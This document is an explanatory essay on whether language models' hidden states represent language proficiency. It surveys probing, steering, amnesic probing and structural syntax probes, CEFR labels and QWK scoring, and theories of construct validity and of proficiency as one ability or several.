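# Whether language models represent graded, multidimensional constructs such as language proficiency

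## Hidden states, probes and proficiency levels

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers for every piece of the text. For about a decade, researchers have trained small models, called probes, to recover properties of the text from those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when probes recovered properties such as word classes and sentence length. Language proficiency is a less obvious candidate for probing because it comes in degrees, has several components (theorists disagree about which), and is measured against a standard set by teachers and examiners.

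A learner of German writes a letter in an examination, and the examiners place it at B1, the third of six levels on a European scale. When a language model processes the same letter, does anything in the numbers inside the model represent B1?

### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts the letter into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each fragment with an identifying number. The model then looks up each token's vector, an ordered list of numbers that it learned in training. These vectors don't yet depend on context, so "bat" gets the same vector in a text about caves as in one about baseball.

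The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose the features that have to do with animals. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the existing vector and does not overwrite it, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

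hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output.

A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. After layer 20, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and what the first 20 layers added. Its length is fixed for a given model, typically at a few thousand numbers, and the individual numbers may not mean anything on their own.

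### One vector for a whole text

A model with 32 layers and hidden-state vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 26 million numbers for a 200-token letter, while the examiners gave the letter one proficiency level. To relate the two, a researcher has to choose a layer and combine its 200 vectors into one.

One common way to turn a text's hidden states into a single vector is to keep only the last token's. In most models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. Ahlers, Brunsmann and Schilling (2025), in *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models*, ran learner texts through Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and kept the last token's hidden state at the last layer. The other common way is to average over all tokens, which suits models whose attention runs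 in both directions. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used seven embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into a single vector. They followed each model's design, using an end-of-text token for four models and an average for the other three.

Ahlers and colleagues gave the model only the learner text. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, put each English examination response inside a grading prompt and took the hidden state at the prompt's final token, just before the model would write its mark. That vector reflects the grading instructions and the upcoming mark as well as the response, so a probe on it measures something slightly different from a probe on the learner text alone.

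The last layer is often a poor choice for probing. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models. In the language models, always probing at 60% of the depth achieved on average 86% of the improvement over the last layer that an exhaustive search could find. For the examination responses, Huang and colleagues found that the signal for the human score usually weakened towards the end of the network, falling to about two-thirds of its peak in the last layer. Ahlers and colleagues probed only the last layer, so they may have missed some of the information Llama-3-8B encodes about a learner's level.

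### The linear probe

The simplest probe is a weighted sum:

predicted score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. In a simplified example, the levels are numbered from A1 = 1 to C2 = 6 and the hidden state has only two entries. With h = (4, 1), w = (0.5, −1) and b = 2, the predicted score is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, which is B1. The probe for the mid-sized model in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's set has 2,560 weights and one b.

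To train the probe, the researcher collects texts with known levels, computes their hidden states, and finds the w and b that bring the predictions closest to the levels, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The language model stays unchanged. If the probe then predicts the levels of texts it was not trained on, the level is decodable from the hidden states.

When a probe has far more weights than training examples, some set of weights will fit the training labels perfectly by accident. Huang and colleagues had 30 responses to the longest of their three writing tasks and 21 to the shortest, far fewer than the entries in a hidden state. Ridge regularisation counters this problem by adding to the squared errors a penalty that grows with the squared size of the weights, so a weight becomes large only if that reduces the errors enough to offset the penalty. Huang and colleagues used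 ridge regression for their linear probes, as did Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan.

A small neural network can replace the weighted sum. It computes many weighted sums of h, passes each through a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and combines the results, sometimes over several rounds. This lets it follow a curve through the space of hidden states or recognise a level whose texts form two separate clusters, while the linear probe can only find a score that rises steadily along one straight line. Ahlers and colleagues use a network with three intermediate layers, of 1,024, 512 and 256 units, that gives a probability for each of the six levels.

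This flexibility requires many more parameters. For the same mid-sized model, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan needed about 6.6 million for a network probe and 2,561 for the linear one. A probe that large may itself compute the level from other information, which is one reason careful studies add controls.

### Directions and steering

The weights w can also be pictured as an arrow in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state along the arrow raises the predicted score, and moving it at right angles to the arrow does not change it. A direction in this sense is a fixed vector along which a property is said to increase.

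Researchers can also get a direction by subtracting averages instead of training a probe. Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite highly rated responses to make each one worse in a single respect, such as grammar, while keeping the rest the same. To get a direction for grammar, they subtracted the average hidden state of the versions with worse grammar from that of the originals.

Steering puts a direction to work. While the model is running, the researcher replaces the hidden state h at some layer with

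h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. Then one looks at the output. Suppose that adding a supposed proficiency direction made a model write like a C1 learner where it had been writing like an A2 learner. That would be evidence that something along the direction affects what the model does, which a probe cannot supply, since a probe only reads. The strength needs care, because a large enough push in any direction will disrupt the output.

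A trained probe's weights may not be the best direction for steering a model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three models, using truthfulness and sentiment, which are simpler properties than proficiency. They built a graded series of directions from a probe-like one to the plain difference of averages, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the direction that read the property best differed from the one that steered best. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages.

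Suppose B1 essays differ from one another mainly in topic. A good probe will then give little weight to features that vary with topic, even if B1 and B2 essays also differ in them on average, because those features make its predictions noisy. The probe's direction therefore tilts away from the line between the average B1 and B2 hidden states, so a probe that predicts proficiency well won't necessarily work well for controlling it.

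### The six levels and where the labels come from

The scale in the example is the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, or CEFR, from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation. It has six levels in three bands: A1 and A2 for basic users, B1 and B2 for independent users, C1 and C2 for proficient users. The companion volume to the Council of Europe's *CEFR* describes each level by what a person can do with the language. For writing, three of the levels come to roughly this:

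| Level | What the writer can do |
|---|---|
| A2 | Put simple phrases and sentences in a row and join them with words like "and", "but" and "because" |
| B1 | Write plain connected text on familiar subjects, one point after another; in a short essay, give an opinion and some reasons for it |
| C1 | Write a well-organised text on a complex subject, bring out what matters, support a view at length, close it properly, and suit tone and style to the reader |

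Grammar hardly appears in these descriptions. A C1 text differs from a B1 text here largely in organisation, argument and fit to the reader, which a model would have to pick up from a whole text rather than from isolated sentences. The Council of Europe also compares proficiency to a rainbow, a continuum that people divide by convention into a few named colours. "B1" names a stretch of that continuum, and researchers number the levels 1 to 6 for convenience.

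Texts labelled with proficiency levels come from learner corpora, which are collections of writing by language learners. MERLIN, one of the most widely used, contains texts from standardised examinations in Czech, German and Italian, to which language experts assigned CEFR levels. Its German part has 1,033 texts, with 331 at B1 and only four at C2. Corpora often have few texts at the ends of the scale, which is why Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan merged C1 and C2. In PEAPL2, a corpus of writing by learners of Portuguese, the label comes from the level of the course the writer was attending rather than from a grading of the text.

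### Scoring the predictions

Counting correct predictions is a poor way to judge a probe on an ordered scale. It treats a B1 text marked as B2 and a B1 text marked as C2 as equally wrong, and it rewards guessing: in MERLIN's Italian part, a probe that answered "B1" every time would be right for 394 of 806 texts. Most studies of essay scoring therefore report quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) traces to work by Cohen in 1968. The definition, in the standard form that Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, set out, is

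QWK = 1 − (Σ pᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ pᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with pᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of texts that the human rater put at level i and the probe at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of levels were independent. N is the number of levels, and pᵢⱼ is the penalty, which grows with the square of the distance between levels i and j.

Take thirty invented texts, ten at each of three levels:

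| Human level | Probe: A2 | Probe: B1 | Probe: B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With three levels, the penalty is 1/4 for an error of one level and 1 for an error of two. The table has eight errors of one level, so the observed penalty is 8 × 1/4 = 2. Every row and column adds up to 10, so the number of texts expected in each cell by chance is 10 × 10 / 30, or about 3.33. The four cells that are one level off contribute 4 × 3.33 × 1/4 = 3.33 to the expected penalty, and the two cells that are two levels off contribute 2 × 3.33 × 1 = 6.67, for a total of 10. QWK is therefore 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

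If 22 predictions are still correct but all eight errors are confusions between A2 and B2, four in each direction, the observed penalty rises to 8 and QWK drops to 0.2. A probe that labelled all thirty texts B1 would have a QWK of exactly 0.

The squared distance treats every step on the scale as equal. Vaughn and Justice mention the objection that a step near the bottom of a scale of essay marks may not equal a step near the top. The same objection applies to CEFR levels.

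### Familiar and unfamiliar corpora

A QWK of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which texts the probe was tested on. Studies usually pool all the available corpora, hold out a random share of the texts for testing (a fifth in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan) and train the probe on the rest. The test texts are new to the probe, but they come from the same examinations and writing tasks as the training texts, and the same raters assigned their levels.

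This leaves room for a shortcut, and the German data in Ahlers and colleagues show how effective it could be. All their A2 and B1 texts come from the MERLIN corpus, while 329 of their 375 C1 and C2 texts come from Falko, a corpus of essays and academic summaries by advanced learners and native speakers. To make up for a shortage of A1 texts, they had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 122 of the 179 at that level. A probe that could only distinguish these three sources would already separate much of the top and bottom of the scale from the middle. Their five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth in rotation, would not reveal this shortcut.

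A held-out corpus test blocks most of that route by keeping a whole corpus out of the training data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan had nine corpora in seven languages. They trained probes on eight and tested them on the ninth, rotating through all nine. The probes did much worse than on the random split.

A new corpus tends to bring new writing tasks, new raters and often a new language all at once, so the drop alone is not enough to identify which of them caused it. The way QWK is calculated can also add to the drop, because one corpus often covers fewer levels than a pool of nine. If the thirty texts above had been fifteen at A2 and fifteen at B1, with the same eight errors of one level split evenly between the two, the penalty expected by chance would have been 3.75 instead of 10, and QWK would have been 0.47 instead of 0.8.

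## What it means for a hidden state to encode a property

Suppose a probe predicted CEFR levels well even in a held-out corpus test. It would still be unclear what the hidden states had to do with proficiency. Researchers often write that a model "encodes" a property, and they may mean any of four things:

1. The property is decodable. Some probe can predict it from the hidden states.
2. The property is easy to decode. A simple probe is enough, and its success comes from the hidden states rather than from what the probe learned in its own training.
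3. The model uses the information. Later layers draw on it to compute the output.
4. The hidden state represents the property. It stands for the property in the model's processing, so it can also be wrong, for example by standing for B2 when the writer is at B1.

These claims are easy to confuse. The tests that distinguish them come largely from work on syntax, the structure that joins words into phrases and sentences. Probing has also had its clearest success with syntax.

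### Syntax trees in hidden states

In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the chef is out of food, even though the words "the store was out of food" appear in sequence. Linguists represent this structure with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Chef" and "was" are six positions apart in the sentence but only one link apart in the tree. The path from "store" to "was" has four links, passing through "to", "ran" and "chef", although the two words are adjacent in the sentence.

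Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain whole trees of this kind. They studied BERT and ELMo, two early language models that had learned from plain text and had never received a tree. Their hypothesis was that words close together in the tree have vectors close together in some part of the space of hidden states. Because hidden states carry much besides syntax, their structural probe looks for a matrix B that keeps the relevant part. Each row of B is a list of weights like the one in a linear probe, so B turns a hidden state into a new vector of weighted sums. The predicted distance between words i and j is

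d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. Training finds the B that brings these predictions closest to the tree distances, over all pairs of words in each sentence of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences that linguists have parsed.

Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better in practice than ordinary ones, and the sentence "Chefs often cook pasta" illustrates a possible reason. The other three words all depend on "cook", so each is one link from "cook" and two links from the others. If "cook" is at (0, 0, 0), "chefs" at (1, 0, 0), "often" at (0, 1, 0) and "pasta" at (0, 0, 1), the squared distance from "cook" to each of the others is 1, and the squared distance between any two of the others is 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the tree exactly. Ordinary distances can't match it, because two words that are each at distance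 1 from "cook" and at distance 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three words can't all be opposite one another.

The recovered tree is the one that connects all the words of a sentence with the smallest total predicted distance. At layer 15 of the larger BERT model, 82.5% of the links were correct, compared with 48.9% when each word is linked to the next. A network with random weights on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors reached 59.8%, which means that much of BERT's score depends on what it learned in training. On the context-free vectors alone, the probe reached 26.8%, which suggests that the probe itself cannot do much parsing. A second probe, which predicts a word's depth in the tree as ‖Bh‖², found the top word of the tree in about 90% of sentences. The syntactic part of the space was also small, since accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows,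 while the hidden states of the larger BERT model have 1,024 entries.

The result supports a strong form of decodability, since one fixed matrix recovers most of the tree across many sentences. It doesn't establish that squared distance best describes how the model stores syntax. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) found that an equally small parser recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages. The method is still in use, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits 64-row structural probes across the layers of newer models.

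*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion essay to the original study, says that a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax.

### What the probe learns by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. In their main example, a probe used ELMo's first layer to predict which of 45 classes, such as noun or verb, each word belonged to. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random class and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "pizza" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Because the classes are random, ELMo cannot have learned them, and a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its class.

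Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real word classes (%) | Random word classes (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 intermediate units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large network does almost as well on random classes, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network helped more reliably than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the usual remedy for over-complex probes.

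Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe predict word classes whether or not the layer encodes them. Selectivity was much lower for dependency links. The simplest probe correctly predicted 89.0% of the real links and 82.4% of the random ones, and a neural network probe did slightly better on the random links than on the real ones.

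The method doesn't carry over directly to proficiency. It relies on words recurring, so that a probe can memorise a word's random class in training and apply it in testing. A learner's letter occurs only once, so memorising a random level for one letter doesn't help with the next. A researcher could instead assign random levels to something that recurs, such as writing tasks, and see how well the probe learned them. A probe that learned them well would be able to recognise the tasks, which might explain part of its success with real levels.

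Barez and colleagues recommend using control tasks and the simplest probe that works. They argue that if only a complex probe succeeds, the property may be "computable from" the hidden state without being "encoded in" it. They also describe an alternative measure that combines a probe's accuracy and complexity, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded when a simpler probe can extract it.

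### Removing information to see whether the model uses it

A model may compute information in one layer and never use it again. To test whether BERT uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) deleted that property from BERT's hidden states and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words.

The deletion starts with a linear probe. If w is its list of weights, the researcher replaces each hidden state h with

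h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts the part of h that lies along w. The probe now gives the same answer for every word. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researcher trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. Since removing anything from a hidden state can do damage, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT's word predictions in this test were right about 94% of the time.

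| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained word classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse word classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

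BERT evidently relies on information about word classes, since deleting it hurts word prediction far more than deleting random directions does. A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicts words just as well when that information is removed. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

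Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency links matter for word prediction too, but the evidence is weaker than the drop in accuracy to 7.1% suggests. Deleting the link types removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much. In a second experiment, which masked the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, both kinds of removal gave an accuracy of 4.67%. The dependency tree is therefore the clearest example of successful decoding, but there is better evidence that the model uses other properties.

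Masking also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Removing information about them now lowered BERT's performance by about one percentage point, slightly more than random removal did. The earlier finding of no drop therefore applied only to one setting and one point in the network. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that performance can survive a deletion because the model holds the same information elsewhere.

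Deleting a property may also remove too much, since it removes anything that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop. Performance recovered for parts of speech but not fully for dependency links.

Researchers now widely regard a probe alone as insufficient evidence that a model uses a property. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) state in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, and need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model. Besides deletion, they describe patching, which copies the relevant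 part of one input's hidden state into another's to see whether the output changes accordingly. Steering is another option.

### Information, use and error

A hidden state may correlate strongly with a property without representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates the difference with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but don't represent it to anything. For a hidden state to represent a property, later processing must be sensitive to what the state is about. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information in this sense is always true, whereas a representation may be false. An extra tree ring grown in an odd year is not an error, but a thermometer reading of 20 degrees in a freezing room is, because the thermometer's function is to show the temperature.

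*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned these ideas into three criteria for language models. A pattern of hidden-state values represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

Suppose a model has read "The chefs who ran to the store" and must choose between "was" and "were", and a probe reads the subject as singular. If the model writes "was", the singular noun "store" may have misled it, and the hidden state arguably misrepresents the subject's number, since that would explain the error. If the model writes "were", it apparently had the right number and the probe is wrong. The criterion thus requires comparing the probe's errors with the model's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the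 same reasoning to a network that judges whether two faces show the same expression. When the part of the network that tracks sameness treats two different inputs as the same, this helps explain the wrong final answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, so that a finding about one task is weak evidence about the model in general. It also drops one of the three criteria, the requirement of misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Even if that is right about the definition, errors are still useful evidence. Two properties that occur together in most texts can be told apart in cases where relying on one of them would give the wrong answer.

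*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling a hidden state belief-like, each of which can be met to a degree. The state should be accurate about facts the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, which means among other things that rewording a sentence does not change what is decoded from the state. It should also be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for both geography and arithmetic, and the model should use it.

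A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that distinguished true from false statements and tested them on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences, so the probes had learned something other than truth. Negation is easy to add to a dataset, but other properties are harder to separate from truth, because almost any statement that researchers can safely label as true is also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists.

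Coherence and uniformity can both be adapted to proficiency. For coherence, a probe should give a learner's letter the same proficiency score if the letter mentions Hamburg instead of Munich. For uniformity, one probe should work across writing tasks and languages, which can be tested on a held-out corpus.

### When a world model counts as learned

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) combines several of these requirements in one definition. "World model" here means a simplified representation of whatever produced the network's input. It doesn't have to include any ability to simulate or plan.

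For the learner's letter, the world w is the learner, with everything that went into writing the letter. An observation function α turns this world into the text. The first layers of the language model, f, turn the text into a hidden state, and a probe g turns the hidden state into a level. A separate function φ leads directly from the world to the level, for which an examiner's judgement can stand in. The hidden state contains a world model if the two routes agree:

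g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice, the agreement only has to be approximate. Both g and φ must be simple, because a complicated enough probe could satisfy the equation for almost any network. Usually, g is a linear probe, while φ can be any judgement that a person can understand and make.

Li and colleagues then rule out cases in which the equation holds for uninteresting reasons. They call a world model learned only if no comparably simple function could compute the property directly from the input, because otherwise the property was already easy to read from the text. They call it emergent only if no simple function could compute the property from the output, since a network that must output a property will contain it. They call it causal if its value predicts some aspect of the network's behavior.

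Their example of the causal condition is a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, and positive ones when they fixed it at one. This is an encouraging precedent for proficiency, because the sentiment labels also came from human judgement.

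The hidden states that Huang and colleagues probed may not meet the emergence condition, because they come from just before the model writes its mark. To look for an emergent world model of proficiency, it would be better to probe a hidden state from a model that has only read the response and has not been asked to mark it.

### A probe that reads text length

In a hypothetical corpus, letters are about 60 words long at A2, 120 at B1 and 180 at B2. If a linear probe finds a direction for length and derives the level from it, its QWK will be high, and the level will be decodable in the plain sense.

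A control task would not expose the problem, because selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise, not which of two correlated properties it reads. The length probe needs just one direction and memorises nothing, so it would do badly on random labels and its selectivity would be high. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim by Barez and colleagues that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, though they acknowledge elsewhere that a probe may detect only a correlate.

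Removing the probe's direction could also mislead. Length helps a language model predict when a letter will close, so the removal might well make the model's predictions worse. The model would then be using the information that the probe found, but as information about length. Giving the labels back to the model, as Elazar and colleagues did, might reveal this, because knowing that a letter is at B1 would restore only a rough idea of its length, and the predictions would not fully recover.

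Suppose an A2 learner writes a rambling letter of 180 words, and the probe classifies it as B2. The hidden state may misrepresent the learner's proficiency, or it may correctly represent the letter's length, which the researcher has mistaken for proficiency. Which is true depends on what the model does next. If it continues the letter with the vocabulary and sentence structure of a B2 writer, it is treating the learner as more proficient than they are. If the only effect is that a closing formula becomes more likely, the hidden state represents length correctly and does not represent proficiency.

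The condition that a world model be learned is the quickest way to rule out the length probe, because a simple function of a letter's word count predicts the level as well as the probe does. This is the reason to compare a probe with a surface baseline. Real data will rarely give such a clear result, since a probe may pick up length together with some grammar. The useful figure is then how far the probe exceeds the baseline, which depends on what the baseline includes. Adding sentence length, word length or counts of grammatical constructions to the baseline would narrow the gap.

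The length probe also fails on coherence and uniformity. Cutting a letter in half would lower the predicted level without changing the writer's proficiency, and if every candidate in a new corpus had to write exactly 150 words, the probe would place them all at the same level.

### Why syntax was easier

Syntax had two advantages in these experiments. One was that its labels follow from an explicit formalism, so anyone can check that "store" and "was" are four links apart by applying the rules. Linguists disagree about some of the rules, such as whether the preposition or the noun should head a phrase like "to the store", but they can say exactly what they disagree about and how it changes the tree. Hewitt and Manning chose distances partly because a model could then differ from the annotators on such points and still show roughly the same overall structure. Explicit formalisms can also be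 compared with each other, and *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) used the structural probe to test whether models' representations fit one formalism better than another.

The other advantage was that researchers could change one feature of a sentence and leave the rest alone. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, generated 80,000 sentences from small grammars, so they knew each sentence's syntax tree in advance. They added adverbs to separate a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", and nested one clause inside another to put the subject deeper in the tree.

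Diego-Simón and colleagues tested structural probes on BERT and on two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They found that the probes tended to link words that were close together in the sentence, a shortcut that average scores on ordinary text had hidden. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the subject and verb were three words apart. In ordinary sentences, the probes did no better on links ten levels down in the syntax tree than plain distances between the unprocessed hidden states. How predictable the words were made little difference, which counts against the suspicion that the probes merely follow common word combinations. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) had raised that suspicion by testing probes on sentences made of nonsense words, and Diego-Simón and colleagues cite it as evidence that good scores may not carry over to such sentences. Overall, the probes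 still recovered far more of the syntax than the baselines did.

An experiment like this is much harder to build for proficiency, because it is hard to know whether an edit changes a text's level. The formalism guarantees that "mouse" is still the subject of "moves" after two adverbs are added. But adding two paragraphs to a B1 letter, or correcting its verb endings, might make it a B2 letter, and the only way to find out is to have the examiners rate it again.

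## What kind of property language proficiency is

Examiners who rate an edited letter infer the writer's proficiency from the text. They don't observe it directly, and neither does a probe. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what makes such an inference valid, and their answers affect what a researcher should expect to find in a model's hidden state.

### Constructs and validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Their main example is proneness to anxiety. A correlation is enough to show that a questionnaire predicts how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. To claim that the questionnaire measures anxiety, a researcher needs a theory made up of laws that connect anxiety to other constructs and to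 things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call this theory a nomological network.

A small network for writing proficiency might include the claims that proficiency rises over a language course, makes a writer's texts easier to follow, and stays the same when the writer moves from one familiar topic to another. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. If the scores jump whenever learners write about their hobbies, either the test or the theory is flawed, and the researcher can't tell which from that result alone.

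The examiners' labels need this kind of support too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist called one easy-going patient rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. The test may sample rigid behaviour just as well as the blotter incident does, so there is no special reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard.

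A measure can become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot. Later they had better reasons: observers agreed on the readings, melting points hardly varied, and a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect. A probe could in principle become more trustworthy than its CEFR labels in the same way, but only with evidence from outside the labels, such as better predictions of how learners cope in a new setting.

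In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. This criterion is simpler but harder to establish, because a good match between predicted and observed correlations isn't enough. In the small network above, for example, general writing skill would also grow over a language course, make texts easier to follow and carry over between topics, so the network can't single out proficiency in the language. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* also gives up nomological networks, but it proposes evaluating theories by how well they explain the evidence and treating test validation as a separate task.

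### One ability or several

Linguists have disagreed for more than fifty years about what language proficiency is. In the 1970s, John Oller analysed an English placement examination at the University of California, Los Angeles. *The Notions of Language Proficiency and Language Dimensionality* (Thirakunkovit, 2018) recounts that every part of the examination correlated strongly with a single factor, a statistical summary of what the parts have in common. Oller called this factor general language proficiency, by analogy with general intelligence, and thought that grammatical knowledge was central to it. Reading, writing, listening and speaking would then all draw on the same ability.

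A large common factor is weaker evidence that proficiency is a single ability than it looks, because one appears whenever the parts of a test all correlate positively. If three subtests correlate at 0.5, any two of them share only 25% of their variance. Yet the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounts for 67% of the total.

Other theorists started from what people need to know to communicate. Canale and Swain's 1980 framework, summarised in *A State of the Art of Communicative Competence Theory* (2015), has three components. Grammatical competence covers sounds, words and sentences. Sociolinguistic competence covers politeness, appropriateness and the rules for connected discourse. Strategic competence is the ability to achieve a communicative goal by verbal or non-verbal means.

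Bachman (1990), in *Communicative language ability*, divides the knowledge differently. Organisational competence includes grammar, vocabulary and the ability to join sentences into a text. Pragmatic competence concerns what a speaker does with an utterance and whether it suits the situation. A speaker may say "It's cold in here" to describe a room, to warn someone not to bring a baby in, or to ask for the heater, and a learner could form the sentence perfectly without being able to use it as a request. Strategic competence is the ability to use all this knowledge in a particular setting. Bachman offers the framework as a guide for research, not as a complete theory, and stresses that the components interact whenever someone uses the language.

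The early evidence for separate components was mixed. Bachman reports that Allen and colleagues (1983) wrote tests of grammatical, discourse and sociolinguistic competence, but the scores did not separate into those three factors. Bachman and Palmer (1982) found that grammar was closely associated with vocabulary, cohesion and organisation, while sociolinguistic competence was distinct. Bachman's later grouping follows that result. Thirakunkovit describes two further studies that counted against a single ability. A 1990 analysis of two English examinations separated oral skills, grammar with reading, and discourse. In 2009, Sawaki, Stricker and Oranje found that a hierarchy of four distinct skills under one general ability best fitted scores on the internet version of TOEFL, an English test for university applicants.

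Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, report wide agreement among language testers that proficiency can be treated as one ability or as several, depending on how finely one describes it and what the scores are for. They analysed the answers of 17,227 people to 25 grammar and 25 vocabulary questions from the British Council's Aptis test. A model with two abilities fitted better than a model with one, but the two correlated at 0.88. In the model that fitted best, each answer depends on a general ability and a smaller one specific to grammar or vocabulary. The specific abilities explained only about 5% of the variation in the answers, so Dunn and McCray saw no compelling reason to report separate scores. They also warn against choosing a model by statistical fit alone.

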